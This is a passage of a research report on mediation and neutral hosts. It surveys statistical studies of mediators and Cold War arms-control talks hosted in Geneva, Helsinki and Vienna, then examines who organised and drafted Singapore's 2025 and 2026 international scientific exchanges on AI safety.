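Egypt and Israel already had strong reasons to settle when Jimmy Carter mediated between them at Camp David in 1978, a case often cited as proof of what a mediator can do. Both had learned how destructive war was, and Anwar Sadat had travelled to Jerusalem the year before, at great risk to his standing at home and among Arab allies. Both governments also stood to lose American goodwill if the talks collapsed. In the Congo war of 1998 to 2002, by contrast, the United Nations, the European Union, Zambia and two African organisations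 all failed before South Africa obtained an agreement. Seven states and several rebel groups were fighting, so Beardsley would not have expected even a good mediator to succeed early.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Rohner cites later work by Beardsley (2009), in which mediators without leverage often took on disputes because stronger ones weren't interested. If those disputes had poor prospects, weak mediators would look worse than they are. Other researchers Rohner reviews argue that states such as Norway gain prestige from successful mediation, which gives them a reason to choose conflicts they expect to settle. In work on how mediation begins, Svensson found that the parties to civil wars accept a mediator only when the fighting does the most harm, but found no such pattern in conflicts between states. A host's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing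 how the host got its cases.

### Attempts to correct for selection

Comparing disputes of similar difficulty, as the table does, is only a partial remedy. Researchers can measure some of what makes a dispute hard, such as the number of deaths or the balance of power, but can't observe that a leader has privately decided to settle. Selection models try to allow for such hidden factors. They estimate two equations together, one for whether a dispute gets a mediator and one for whether mediation succeeds, and let the same hidden factors influence both.

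Beardsley tested whether mediation works better between rivals of similar strength. An ordinary model of 113 mediated crises gave a coefficient of −1.7 for inequality of power, with a standard error of 2.2, indistinguishable from no effect. A selection model of 378 crises, most of them without a mediator, gave −4.2 with a standard error of 1.4, clear evidence that inequality made mediation less effective. Estimates from the SHERFACS data changed in the same way. Beardsley concluded that earlier researchers had missed the effect because they looked only at mediated cases, and that simple comparisons also understate how effective strong mediators are.

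However, the correction relies on the strong assumption that the hidden factors that bring in a mediator are exactly the ones that make mediation succeed. Beardsley defends this by arguing that the two decisions have similar causes and happen close together in time. But the model in effect treats almost every conflict without a mediator as one in which mediation would have failed. As a result, factors that attract mediators tend to look as if they also help mediation succeed.

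In the SHERFACS data, mediation was less likely to succeed in conflicts that other parties had joined according to the ordinary model (−0.47), but more likely according to the selection model (+0.60). Yet the selection model's coefficients, with the other variables at zero, imply that mediators succeed in about 72% of the phases they enter without joiners and 52% of those with joiners. They also imply that mediators enter phases with joiners more than four times as often. The positive coefficient would be a reason for optimism only if the conflicts that mediators did not enter really were hopeless.

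Success also means different things in the two data sets. For the ICB crises, mediation counts as effective if it was the most important factor in resolving the tension, which is a matter of judgment. In SHERFACS, mediation counts as successful as long as the phase did not end in escalation or in the collapse of one side.

*Dispute or Mediator?* reports that forceful strategies and mediation by several third parties remained more effective after controls for selection. It also finds that mediation failed more often when a third party initiated it than when the warring sides did. That is a bad sign for hosts of AI talks, who usually send the invitations. But rivals who ask for a mediator have already shown that they want to settle, so they would probably have done better anyway.

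### Biased mediators against neutral ones

Kydd's first model implies that a government will believe a warning only from a mediator on its own side, and several statistical studies have also found that bias helps. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) draws on data about civil wars from 1989 to 2003, in which mediators biased towards the government were particularly good at obtaining settlements. Svensson explains this more by trust than by information. A government fears that rebels will exploit the recognition and power a settlement gives them. If the rebels accept a mediator from the government's camp, they are less likely to do so, which makes it easier for the government to sign.

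Biased mediators also more often secured agreements that included power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and third-party security guarantees. Those who favoured rebels tended to obtain political power-sharing and third-party guarantees, while those who favoured governments tended to obtain territorial power-sharing and amnesties for the government side. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they hurry the parties into an agreement at the expense of its quality. A host of AI talks faces a similar temptation if it wants a joint statement before its summit closes.

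Other researchers disagree. Rauchhaus (2006), cited by Rohner, found that biased and impartial mediators both helped to produce agreements but that impartial ones did better. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute tend not to step in. If so, the data are a poor guide to what mediation could achieve. Beber supports the claim about bias with qualitative evidence, so it challenges the statistical findings without providing a rival estimate.

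Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. The argument concerns major powers that might enforce a settlement militarily, as the United States and Britain did in the Balkans. A heavily biased power succeeds because both sides are certain it would use force, while an unbiased power succeeds by looking for terms that both can accept. A mildly biased power does worst, since it is too partial to act as an honest mediator and nobody is sure it would fight. This argument depends on a threat of force, and no host of AI talks is going to enforce a safety agreement on China or the United States. It therefore doesn't show that Singapore, the United Kingdom and India, which lean towards Washington on semiconductors, would do worst as hosts.

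The studies also disagree because they measure different things. Svensson's results come from civil wars, where one side is a recognised state and the other usually wants recognition. The United States and China are both already recognised, so much of the reason a mediator biased toward the government reassures it does not apply to them. Svensson also classes a mediation effort as biased if any one of the mediators is, so neutral mediators who worked alongside a biased one may deserve part of the credit for some of the successes counted as biased mediation.

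Combinations of mediators may be the most relevant to AI. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) measures whether the biases of several mediators in the same effort offset one another. According to the paper, peace is more likely when each side has a mediator that leans its way, because both then have less reason to fear that the other will break its promises. The Singapore exchange's mixed secretariat is similar in composition, but its members are not there to guarantee anything.

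According to Svensson, neutral states can also help in ways that a count of settlements would miss, such as starting negotiations or bringing in a power that can finish them. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, not between Israelis and Palestinians, which helped turn Washington from Israel's supporter into a peacemaker. Svensson writes that many now consider this result more lasting than what Norway achieved through the Oslo talks.

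### Agreements that come sooner and last less well

A mediator's pressure can produce an agreement that the parties would not have reached alone and may not want to keep once the pressure has gone. *Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley 2008) tested this on the crises of 1918 to 2001. Mediation made it easier to find terms in the short run, but the resulting peace became more fragile as the mediator's influence faded and the parties' demands changed. Rohner singles out this study because, unlike most earlier work, it modelled the choice to mediate as well as the outcome.

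Ruhe and Volg re-examined the evidence in *Sticks and carrots for peace* and reached a different conclusion. They found that peace was substantially more stable after manipulative mediation than after no mediation. This advantage shrank over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years, but it did not become a disadvantage.

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Suppose that peace after a mediated crisis has a 5% chance of breaking down in each of the first three years and a 15% chance in every later year, while after an unmediated crisis the chance is always 12%. From the fourth year, the mediated peace has the higher yearly risk. But after five years 62% of the mediated cases are still at peace, compared with 53% of the others, and the lead disappears only in the tenth year. A researcher who tracks the yearly risk will report that mediation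 makes peace more fragile later on, while one who counts the cases still at peace will report that mediation helps.

*Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley's reply to Ruhe and Volg, accepted that counting surviving cases makes the trade-off clearer for policymakers, but maintained that ignoring changes in the yearly risk misses important tests of the theory. Ruhe and Volg had found no relationship between lighter forms of mediation and later stability, and Beardsley agreed that the benefit was smaller than in the original analysis. That weakens the earlier finding that facilitation does most to lower tension in the long run. Hosting is one of the lightest forms of help, so the statistical evidence gives little reason to expect lasting effects from hosting alone.

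### Applying the results to AI meetings

Rohner warns against reading any of the findings on mediators' style or identity as causal, because no researcher has found a source of random variation in who mediates. The findings are also hard to apply to AI because the studies count signed agreements, escalation and years without fighting, while meetings on AI mostly produce research agendas, joint statements and personal contacts. Scientists who sign the Singapore Consensus do not give up territory or weapons, so a high rate of agreement among them is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a limit on their most advanced systems.

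There are also too few AI meetings for a statistical study of their own. About a dozen have taken place since 2023, and they differ all at once in the host's size and alliances, the guest list and the topic. Researchers could still follow smaller outcomes, such as whether a laboratory adopts a test that a rival presented, or whether participants contact each other after an accident. They would also need to know which invitations Washington or Beijing turned down. Such refusals seldom become public, so the record consists largely of meetings that both sides already wanted to attend.

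## Historical record: neutral and non-aligned hosts of Cold War arms talks

Governments have published many of their Cold War files, which include records of sites that one side turned down, private rankings of possible hosts, and accounts of how diplomats changed a draft before presenting it. This evidence, which the record on AI talks mostly lacks, is the best indication of what a host added, because it shows what else the two governments would have accepted.

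Five cases are too few to establish a success rate, and historians remember these five partly because most led to something. The published documents are largely American, so Soviet motives remain partly guesswork. A single case can still disprove a general claim, such as that rivals need neutral ground to conclude an arms treaty.

### Geneva, 1958: a technical meeting with political assumptions

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. This put pressure on the US government to do the same, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. President Eisenhower first wanted scientists from both sides to study whether anyone could detect a secret test.

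Switzerland had a small part in arranging the meeting. On 24 May Eisenhower (1958) proposed Geneva, subject to Swiss consent. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the Swiss embassy had already agreed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Moscow but was willing to go to Geneva, and in June Eisenhower declined Moscow. Using Geneva saved the two governments an argument about the location, but both wanted the meeting and would probably have held it somewhere else if the Swiss had refused.

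The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville's account for the CIA, describes two days of argument over the agenda. The Soviet delegates wanted a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted that the meeting was technical, not political. The Soviet side asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way.

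The technical agenda still contained a political question. Seismographs can pick up an underground explosion, but a small one looks much like an earthquake, and telling them apart requires more stations as the explosions get smaller. Somebody therefore had to decide how small a secret test the two sides could tolerate. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based on the negotiating records and interviews, show that the US government never decided this and left it to its scientists. The delegates considered three systems, whose reach Western scientists estimated in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT:

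| System | Control stations | Estimated reach underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
| First Western calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| Agreed system | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 on ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, but few at 1 kiloton |

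James Fisk, who led the Western delegation, asked Washington whether the last of these was an acceptable risk and got no answer. The experts recommended it anyway, and diplomats used its number of stations as their starting point for three years. The American scientists also had orders that any system must cover mainland China. They could not mention China because their government did not recognise its Communist government, so they had to ask for a "worldwide" system.

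The Soviet delegates made real concessions, accepting 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 staff each, occasional flights over it with foreign observers on board, and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union planned to test in secret while the West kept its word. Scoville writes that every Western representative he spoke to about this had changed their mind by the end. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. The resulting pause in testing lasted until the Soviet Union broke it in 1961.

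The scientific agreement did not last as long. It depended on measurements from one underground explosion of 1.7 kilotons. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, five of which gave useful data. American seismologists concluded that detection was considerably harder than the experts had thought. Scientists met in Geneva again in November 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) uses the verbatim records to show how they divided.

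The two delegations fitted different formulas to the same explosions. The Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet scientists M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons. A one-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, so the lower magnitude meant looking for an explosion among many more earthquakes. The Americans put the number of comparable earthquakes at 25,000 a year, and the Soviet scientists eventually put it at 3,000. The 1958 estimate had been 10,000.

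Hans Bethe supported a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both Americans defended a theory that setting off an explosion in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet scientists rejected the theory. Each scientist's position on it matched his nationality, though Barth found no evidence that either side argued in bad faith.

The 1958 and 1959 meetings were both held in Geneva, with Fisk and Yevgeny Fedorov leading the main delegations each time, so the location cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. In 1958 the Soviet government wanted an agreed report enough to make concessions for it, and the scientists had very little data to disagree about. By 1959 a treaty depended on the numbers. A scientific consensus on AI could break down in the same way if governments attached obligations to it.

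### The eight non-aligned members of the disarmament committee

The three nuclear powers spent more than three years in Geneva trying to turn the experts' report into a treaty, and gave up in January 1962. They resumed talks that March in a larger body, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, also in Geneva. Five of its members belonged to NATO, although France stayed away, and five to the Warsaw Pact. The other eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). These eight took part in the talks and could propose terms, so they acted more like mediators than Switzerland, which provided only the location.

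The rival powers chose the non-aligned members themselves. Khrushchev first wanted five, including Ghana and Indonesia. The American government rejected that list, asked for a European state and more Latin American ones, and eventually got Burma, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which Jacobson and Stein describe as less anti-Western than Ghana and Indonesia. The selection effect was very direct here, because a state that either rival seriously distrusted never got a seat.

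The main dispute was about inspection. The Western governments wanted international inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government replied that each country's own instruments were good enough and that inspectors would be spies. On 16 April 1962 the eight non-aligned states presented a joint memorandum suggesting a network built on existing observation posts and a commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, to examine the data. If the commission could not explain an event, the country concerned "could invite" it to visit.

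That wording left open whether a country could refuse inspectors. An earlier draft had stated the duty to accept them more clearly, but the Indian delegate, Arthur Lall, insisted on changing it. Lall thought the change placed the text more evenly between the two sides, though American officials thought it made the document less intelligent.

The memorandum's ambiguity got both sides to discuss the same text but didn't bring their positions closer. The Soviet delegate accepted it as a basis for negotiation within three days, and the American delegate promised to consider it seriously. Each read it as support for what his government already wanted. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* shows that four weeks later, most of the American delegates' statements on a test ban were about the memorandum, but the delegates were taking care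 not to give up any part of their position. In the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Soviet delegate calls the Western governments insincere for claiming to accept the memorandum while still asking about inspection.

Western delegates asked the eight whether inspection would be compulsory. The eight refused to interpret their own text because they had only just managed to agree on it, they feared that an answer would align them with one side, and some worried that they lacked the technical knowledge. Only Sweden's delegation always had technical advisers. The American government suggested that one or more of the eight join the private talks of the three nuclear powers, but the Soviet government refused. On 26 April, ten days after the memorandum, the United States resumed atmospheric testing.

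Jacobson and Stein conclude that moving the talks to the new committee did not seem to bring a treaty any closer during those months, but they credit its members with some indirect influence. The American tests drew criticism in the committee, in other capitals and in the United States, which helped start a review in Washington. In August the Western governments proposed a treaty that left out underground tests. Brazil's delegate had argued in March for immediately stopping the tests that were easy to detect, and the American and British leaders had already offered to stop atmospheric tests the previous September. The eight could make it more embarrassing to continue testing, but they could not find wording that resolved a disagreement about inspectors.

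### Moscow, 1963: a treaty without neutrals

The first major arms control treaty of the Cold War came from a meeting in Moscow, one rival's capital, with no neutral or non-aligned state present. American, British and Soviet delegations began work on 15 July 1963, using the Western draft of August 1962 as their basis, and initialled the treaty ten days later. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because it allowed underground tests, it needed no inspectors.

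Jacobson and Stein, like Barth, point to changes that no host could have brought about. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The Soviet leaders were quarrelling openly with China and, like the Americans, had begun to worry about other countries getting nuclear weapons. Both sides had also just finished large series of tests and had probably learned most of what they wanted from them. Only six American officials outside the White House could read the delegation's cables, secrecy that a committee of eighteen could not have offered.

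Britain, an American ally, was the third party that helped most. Its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pressed Washington for a test ban for years, and Britain controlled Christmas Island, where the United States wanted to test. In April 1963 the British persuaded an unenthusiastic American government to join them in a letter to Khrushchev, in which Macmillan and President Kennedy offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. The letter started the exchange that led to the July meeting. Jacobson and Stein attribute Britain's unusual influence mainly to its nuclear weapons. That source of influence is closer to the leverage that Zartman and Touval emphasised than to anything a neutral host could provide.

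The standing committee in Geneva still gave the United States and the Soviet Union a place to pursue a smaller agreement while their main dispute was deadlocked. In April 1963 the Soviet delegate announced there that his government would consider an American proposal for a direct communications link, and the two countries signed the "hot line" agreement on 20 June.

### Helsinki and Vienna as sites for SALT

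The American and Soviet governments announced the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in July 1968 but did not start them until late 1969. Gerard Smith, who directed the US arms control agency, wanted a site that would reduce what he called the "circus" around the talks. The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that in June 1969 he ranked Washington and Moscow first, then Vienna, then Geneva, and Helsinki last.

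The talks nevertheless opened in Helsinki. In September the US secretary of state told the Finnish foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, that Washington was thinking of proposing the city. Karjalainen answered that Finland would be pleased to host if both powers wanted it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969). The next month the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, suggested starting in Helsinki and moving on to Vienna, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1969) shows. The delegations exchanged preliminary views in Helsinki from 17 November to 22 December and opened the main talks in Vienna on 16 April 1970, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975).

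Neither Finland nor Austria had a say in the substance of the SALT talks. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* (1969) describes how the American and Soviet ambassadors jointly invited Finland's leaders to a cocktail party. The sessions alternated between Helsinki and Vienna until 1972. According to Russian Life (2007), the delegations settled in Geneva for the second round of SALT because moving between sites had been an administrative burden.

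The talks led to a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The delegations in Helsinki and Vienna did much of the detailed work, but the leaders and their closest advisers settled important questions elsewhere. The State Department's document collection *SALT I, 1969–1972* devotes a chapter to national security adviser Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Moscow and what followed in the month before the summit.

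Smith's ranking is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the hosts. His preferred option needed no third country, and Vienna and Geneva were also available. The talks would almost certainly have gone ahead without Finland, and very probably without any neutral state. Finland and Austria were convenient for both powers because they gave the two large delegations quiet places to work for two and a half years.

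### Drafting compromises in the Helsinki process

Neutral states had more influence in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, where every participant had a veto. In May 1969 Finland offered to host a conference on European security and sent the offer to the United States and Canada as well as to European governments. Preparatory talks began near Helsinki in November 1972, and the leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. The Act covered borders, trade and human rights, and included modest military measures such as advance notice of large manoeuvres.

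The Soviet government had wanted a European conference since the 1950s, mainly to confirm the postwar borders, so one would probably have taken place without Finland. The Finnish offer helped because Western governments could accept it without appearing to join a Soviet initiative.

Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia formed the core of a loose neutral and non-aligned group, which also included Cyprus and Malta. Its members often disagreed, but their diplomats could draft a compromise so that neither alliance had to adopt the other's text. At the follow-up meeting in Madrid, which opened in 1980, the group presented a draft final document in December 1981. Poland had declared martial law a few days earlier, and Western governments were unwilling to sign an agreement. The group presented a revised draft in March 1983, and the conference adopted a final document that September.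 This suggests that the group's drafting skill was useful only once the governments were ready to agree.

The Madrid document set up a conference on military confidence-building, held in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986. Diplomats from neutral states coordinated the informal groups that prepared the text. The 35 governments agreed to announce most exercises of at least 13,000 troops six weeks in advance and to accept a limited number of inspections that they could not refuse. The eight non-aligned states had left this kind of commitment vague in 1962.

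The Soviet government made the Stockholm agreement possible by dropping its objection to inspection under Mikhail Gorbachev. In August 1986 it sent the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to announce the change. The neutral states also had their own interests. Switzerland and Sweden depended on calling up reserves in a crisis and did not want to reveal too much about how they would do it. As hosts and drafters, the neutral states could not bring about the Soviet change of policy, but they had a usable text and working groups ready when it came.

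The neutrals would have been harder to replace in this case than in the other four. Two alliances with strict positions would have struggled to write a text acceptable to 35 governments. They might have found other drafters, perhaps among their own smaller members, but agreement would probably have taken longer.

### Scientists' channels: Pugwash and IIASA

Scientists also met without their governments, in what diplomats now call Track 2 talks. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, at a meeting paid for by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Canada belonged to NATO, so even this channel did not start on neutral ground. But Canada's visa rules were a practical advantage at a time when the United States was turning away some foreign scientists.

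The Pugwash conferences, as the series became known, were private meetings whose ideas governments could take up or ignore. At a conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic seismic stations to get around the dispute over inspectors. Khrushchev offered to accept a few of them that December. In July 1963, as Jacobson and Stein record, he was still arguing that automatic stations combined with national instruments made inspection unnecessary. The treaty signed the next month did not use the idea because it left out underground tests, which the stations were meant to monitor.

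Individuals could carry messages too. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, visited Khrushchev in the spring of 1963 and, at Kennedy's request, assured him that the president really wanted a test ban. After returning, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech. Kennedy, who was already planning one, gave it in June, and Khrushchev praised it warmly. Cousins did this without the help of a neutral country, though he needed both leaders' trust.

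The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) was a more permanent arrangement. Scientific academies and similar bodies from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in 1972. Austria provided a former imperial palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna, for a token rent. The researchers avoided weapons and produced joint research on energy, water, population and other civilian problems. These were areas of mutual interest, similar to those the Singapore Consensus identifies for AI.

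The institute depended on its members for its existence, but not on Austria, because other countries had offered sites for it. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration withdrew American government support, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership. A private learned society, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, took over the American seat, and the institute survived. Austria had done nothing to cause the withdrawal and could have done little to prevent it. The membership rules helped more, because they allowed a private body to replace one that depended on the government.

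### Pressure on Switzerland and Finland

The two states that hosted most of these meetings were less neutral than they appeared. In 1951 the US government wanted European neutrals to join its restrictions on selling strategic goods to Communist countries. It threatened Switzerland with economic sanctions, and the Swiss government agreed to cut this trade. The Hotz–Linder agreement, named after the two sides' negotiators, was informal. The historian Sacha Zala told SWI (2024) that the Swiss avoided a formal treaty to preserve their neutrality on paper.

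The Swiss gave in reluctantly. *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*, sent by the American envoy in Bern in July 1951, relays Harold Linder's report of the talks. The Swiss insisted that nobody had officially given them the original list of restricted goods, and Linder's side replied that the French had done so the year before. Sweden faced similar demands, and a US National Security Council paper that the State Department later published notes Swedish assurances about re-exporting strategic goods.

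The agreement cost Switzerland fairly little. *Swiss economic relations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War* describes that trade as unimportant for the economy as a whole but vital for some exporters, especially machinery makers. The Swiss continued to distinguish between cooperating with the Western embargo and joining it. In the CIA's later assessment, *Switzerland*, American analysts complained that Bern refused to consult them about particularly sensitive exports because it regarded doing so as equivalent to membership of CoCom, the committee that coordinated the embargo.

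Geneva continued to host talks after the Hotz–Linder agreement. Soviet leaders attended a summit there in 1955, and Khrushchev accepted the city for the experts' meeting in 1958. The Soviet government may not have known the details of the agreement, or it may have known and not cared, since it needed Geneva as a meeting place and Swiss export controls did not make the city less suitable. Only Soviet files could show which explanation is right. The agreement's secrecy also limits the comparison with Singapore, which signed the non-binding Pax Silica declaration publicly.

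Finland faced heavier constraints, from the Soviet side. Its 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union obliged it to resist, with Soviet help if necessary, any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory by Germany or its allies. In October 1961 the Soviet government invoked the treaty to ask for military consultations. President Urho Kekkonen travelled to Siberia and persuaded Khrushchev to postpone them, and Kekkonen's main opponent in the coming election withdrew. Western critics called a small state's habit of deferring to a powerful neighbour "Finlandisation".

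Such doubts may explain why Smith ranked Helsinki last in 1969, although Vienna and Geneva also had more experience with large conferences. Washington went to Helsinki anyway, probably because Finland offered only a meeting place and the Americans did not have to take its word about Soviet intentions.

Hosting also helped Finland answer its critics, since each meeting that Western governments attended was evidence that they treated the country as neutral. In 1975, six years after Smith's ranking, President Gerald Ford went to Helsinki to sign the Final Act alongside Brezhnev.

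## Case record: Singapore's scientific exchanges of 2025 and 2026

Singapore's International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety lasted one day in 2025 and two days in 2026, while the scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 had more than seven weeks. Each meeting in Singapore led to a published text that lists everyone who worked on it. The lists show who drafted each text, who commented, and how the balance between American and Chinese institutions changed in a year.

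### How the first exchange came about

Singapore held the first Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, when it also launched a new national AI strategy. The participants drew up 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them on governance and safety. The second conference, on 26 April 2025, became the first International Scientific Exchange. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) told the participants they would now move "from questions to action" by writing a roadmap for safety research.

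Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* names IMDA as the organiser, with support from the digital ministry. An AFP report in The Star, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025), calls Max Tegmark a conference organiser, while Teo (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, credits Yoshua Bengio and other experts with leading the exchange. Officials and scientists evidently organised the exchange together, but it is unclear from these accounts who proposed it. They name no outside sponsor, so IMDA probably paid most of the costs. It is also unclear how the organisers chose their guests, although Teo thanked the scientists on the planning committee for shaping the programme.

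The timing made it easier to attract participants. About 8,500 people were coming to Singapore that week for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main academic meetings in machine learning. Many researchers therefore had another reason to make the trip and another invitation to show an employer or a visa officer.

Singapore also had a working partner in Beijing, Concordia AI, before it sent any invitations. On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop for more than 20 people on safety testing. The foundation's executive director, Lee Wan Sie, also works for IMDA and helped write the consensus text the following spring.

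### Five hours of discussion

Three of the planning committee's eight members worked in the United States, two in Canada, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Singapore. The committee wrote a draft before the meeting, based mainly on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that Bengio chairs. It also used lists of research priorities, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, the British AI safety institute and NIST, the US government's standards agency (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). NIST sent nobody to Singapore, so its published work was the nearest thing to an American government contribution.

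All the participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person, over several rounds. *Programme for SCAI 2025* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) lists four hours of main sessions and one hour in smaller groups for the day. More than 100 people attended, so dividing the main sessions equally would have given each person less than two and a half minutes. The finished text came out 12 days later, on 8 May. Most of the content must therefore have come from the committee's draft and the written comments.

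Song and colleagues describe the "consensus" text as bringing together points of broad agreement, which requires less than a vote or a signature on each recommendation. They also state that contributors gave their own views and not necessarily those of their employers, so an OpenAI researcher's name in the list does not commit OpenAI to the research agenda.

### A larger Chinese role in 2026

In late January 2026, Teo said that Singapore was still assessing whether a second exchange was needed and what would make it useful. Less than four weeks later, at the New Delhi summit, Singapore announced that it would go ahead with one (MDDI, *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

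Outside groups helped review the first text. Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* advertised a workshop in Singapore on what had changed since 2025 and what the next version should emphasise. Concordia AI ran the workshop with two other non-profits, the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and IMDA supported it. The process was more open than the exchange itself, because anyone working in the field could apply, even without having read the first text. The workshop drew 38 sign-ups.

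The table compares the lists in the two published texts. It sorts people by institution, not nationality, and includes committee members and writers. Some people have more than one employer, and the 2026 list also includes a secretariat, so small differences mean little.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People named | About 113 | About 120 |
| At American institutions | About 40 | About 30 |
| At Chinese institutions | 15 | 22 |
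| At Singaporean institutions | About 20 | About 30 |
| Committee seats held by Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | 10 | 6 |
| Staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group | 0 | 4 |
| US federal agencies | None | None |

The most important change was in who drafted the text. None of the five people who coordinated the writing in 2025 worked for a Chinese institution. In 2026 Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers, with Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge, and Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia AI, was among the other coordinators. Chinese institutions, which had previously helped plan the text and commented on it, were now writing it. Singapore's exchange thus gave both sides a place on the writing team, unlike the Helsinki process, in which neutral diplomats did the drafting.

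China's large technology companies were also new to the exchange in 2026. They came five months after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, which suggests that the signing did not deter them. The subject may have attracted them, because the 2026 exchange added a second report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues drew on input from the companies that build these agents. A firm that sells agents has a commercial reason to help define good practice for them, whatever it thinks of Singapore's foreign policy.

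American attendance fell, although all five of the large American developers still sent someone. One possible reason is that ICLR, which had brought many American researchers to the city the year before, was no longer there. The lists alone can't rule out a loss of interest.

About 40 of the 120 people named in 2026 worked for non-profits and think tanks, about 35 for universities or public research institutes, about 20 for companies, and about 20 for governments or international bodies. Half of the officials came from IMDA. Among the Chinese institutions, Shanghai AI Lab had the most people, with five, followed by Concordia AI with four.

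The US federal government was absent from both exchanges. The only American public official in the 2025 list is Jiahao Chen of New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation. The 2026 list has two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to China's industry ministry, so Chinese officials could get a first-hand account from their own staff. The US government would have had to rely on companies and non-profits, or on the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. The link to formal policy that USIP recommends was therefore much more direct for China than for the United States.

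### Why both sides come, and what Singapore gains

Tegmark told WIRED in May 2025 that Singapore suits the role because it gets along with both the United States and China and will not build the most advanced AI itself. Singapore's own diplomacy offers some support for the first point. Teo told the 2025 exchange that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and that AI safety had been a focus of its 2024 digital policy dialogue with China.

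Because of the second point, guests need not fear that their host is collecting ideas for a competing model. It also gives Singapore an interest that neither rival has, because a country that will use both American and Chinese systems suffers if either kind fails. Singapore is therefore closer than a supplier of either to the exploitation-averse go-between in Kydd's model of trust.

Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, explained Singapore's interest by comparing AI with air travel. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but its airport handles millions of passengers, so it has to care how others build and maintain aircraft. Similarly, a country that wants wide use of AI in its region has to care about the safety of models it did not make. Teo also rejected the idea that a state can protect its sovereignty by keeping all its AI at home. Most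 countries that tried this would have to do without the best systems. A small state in that position has more to gain from taking part in the discussion.

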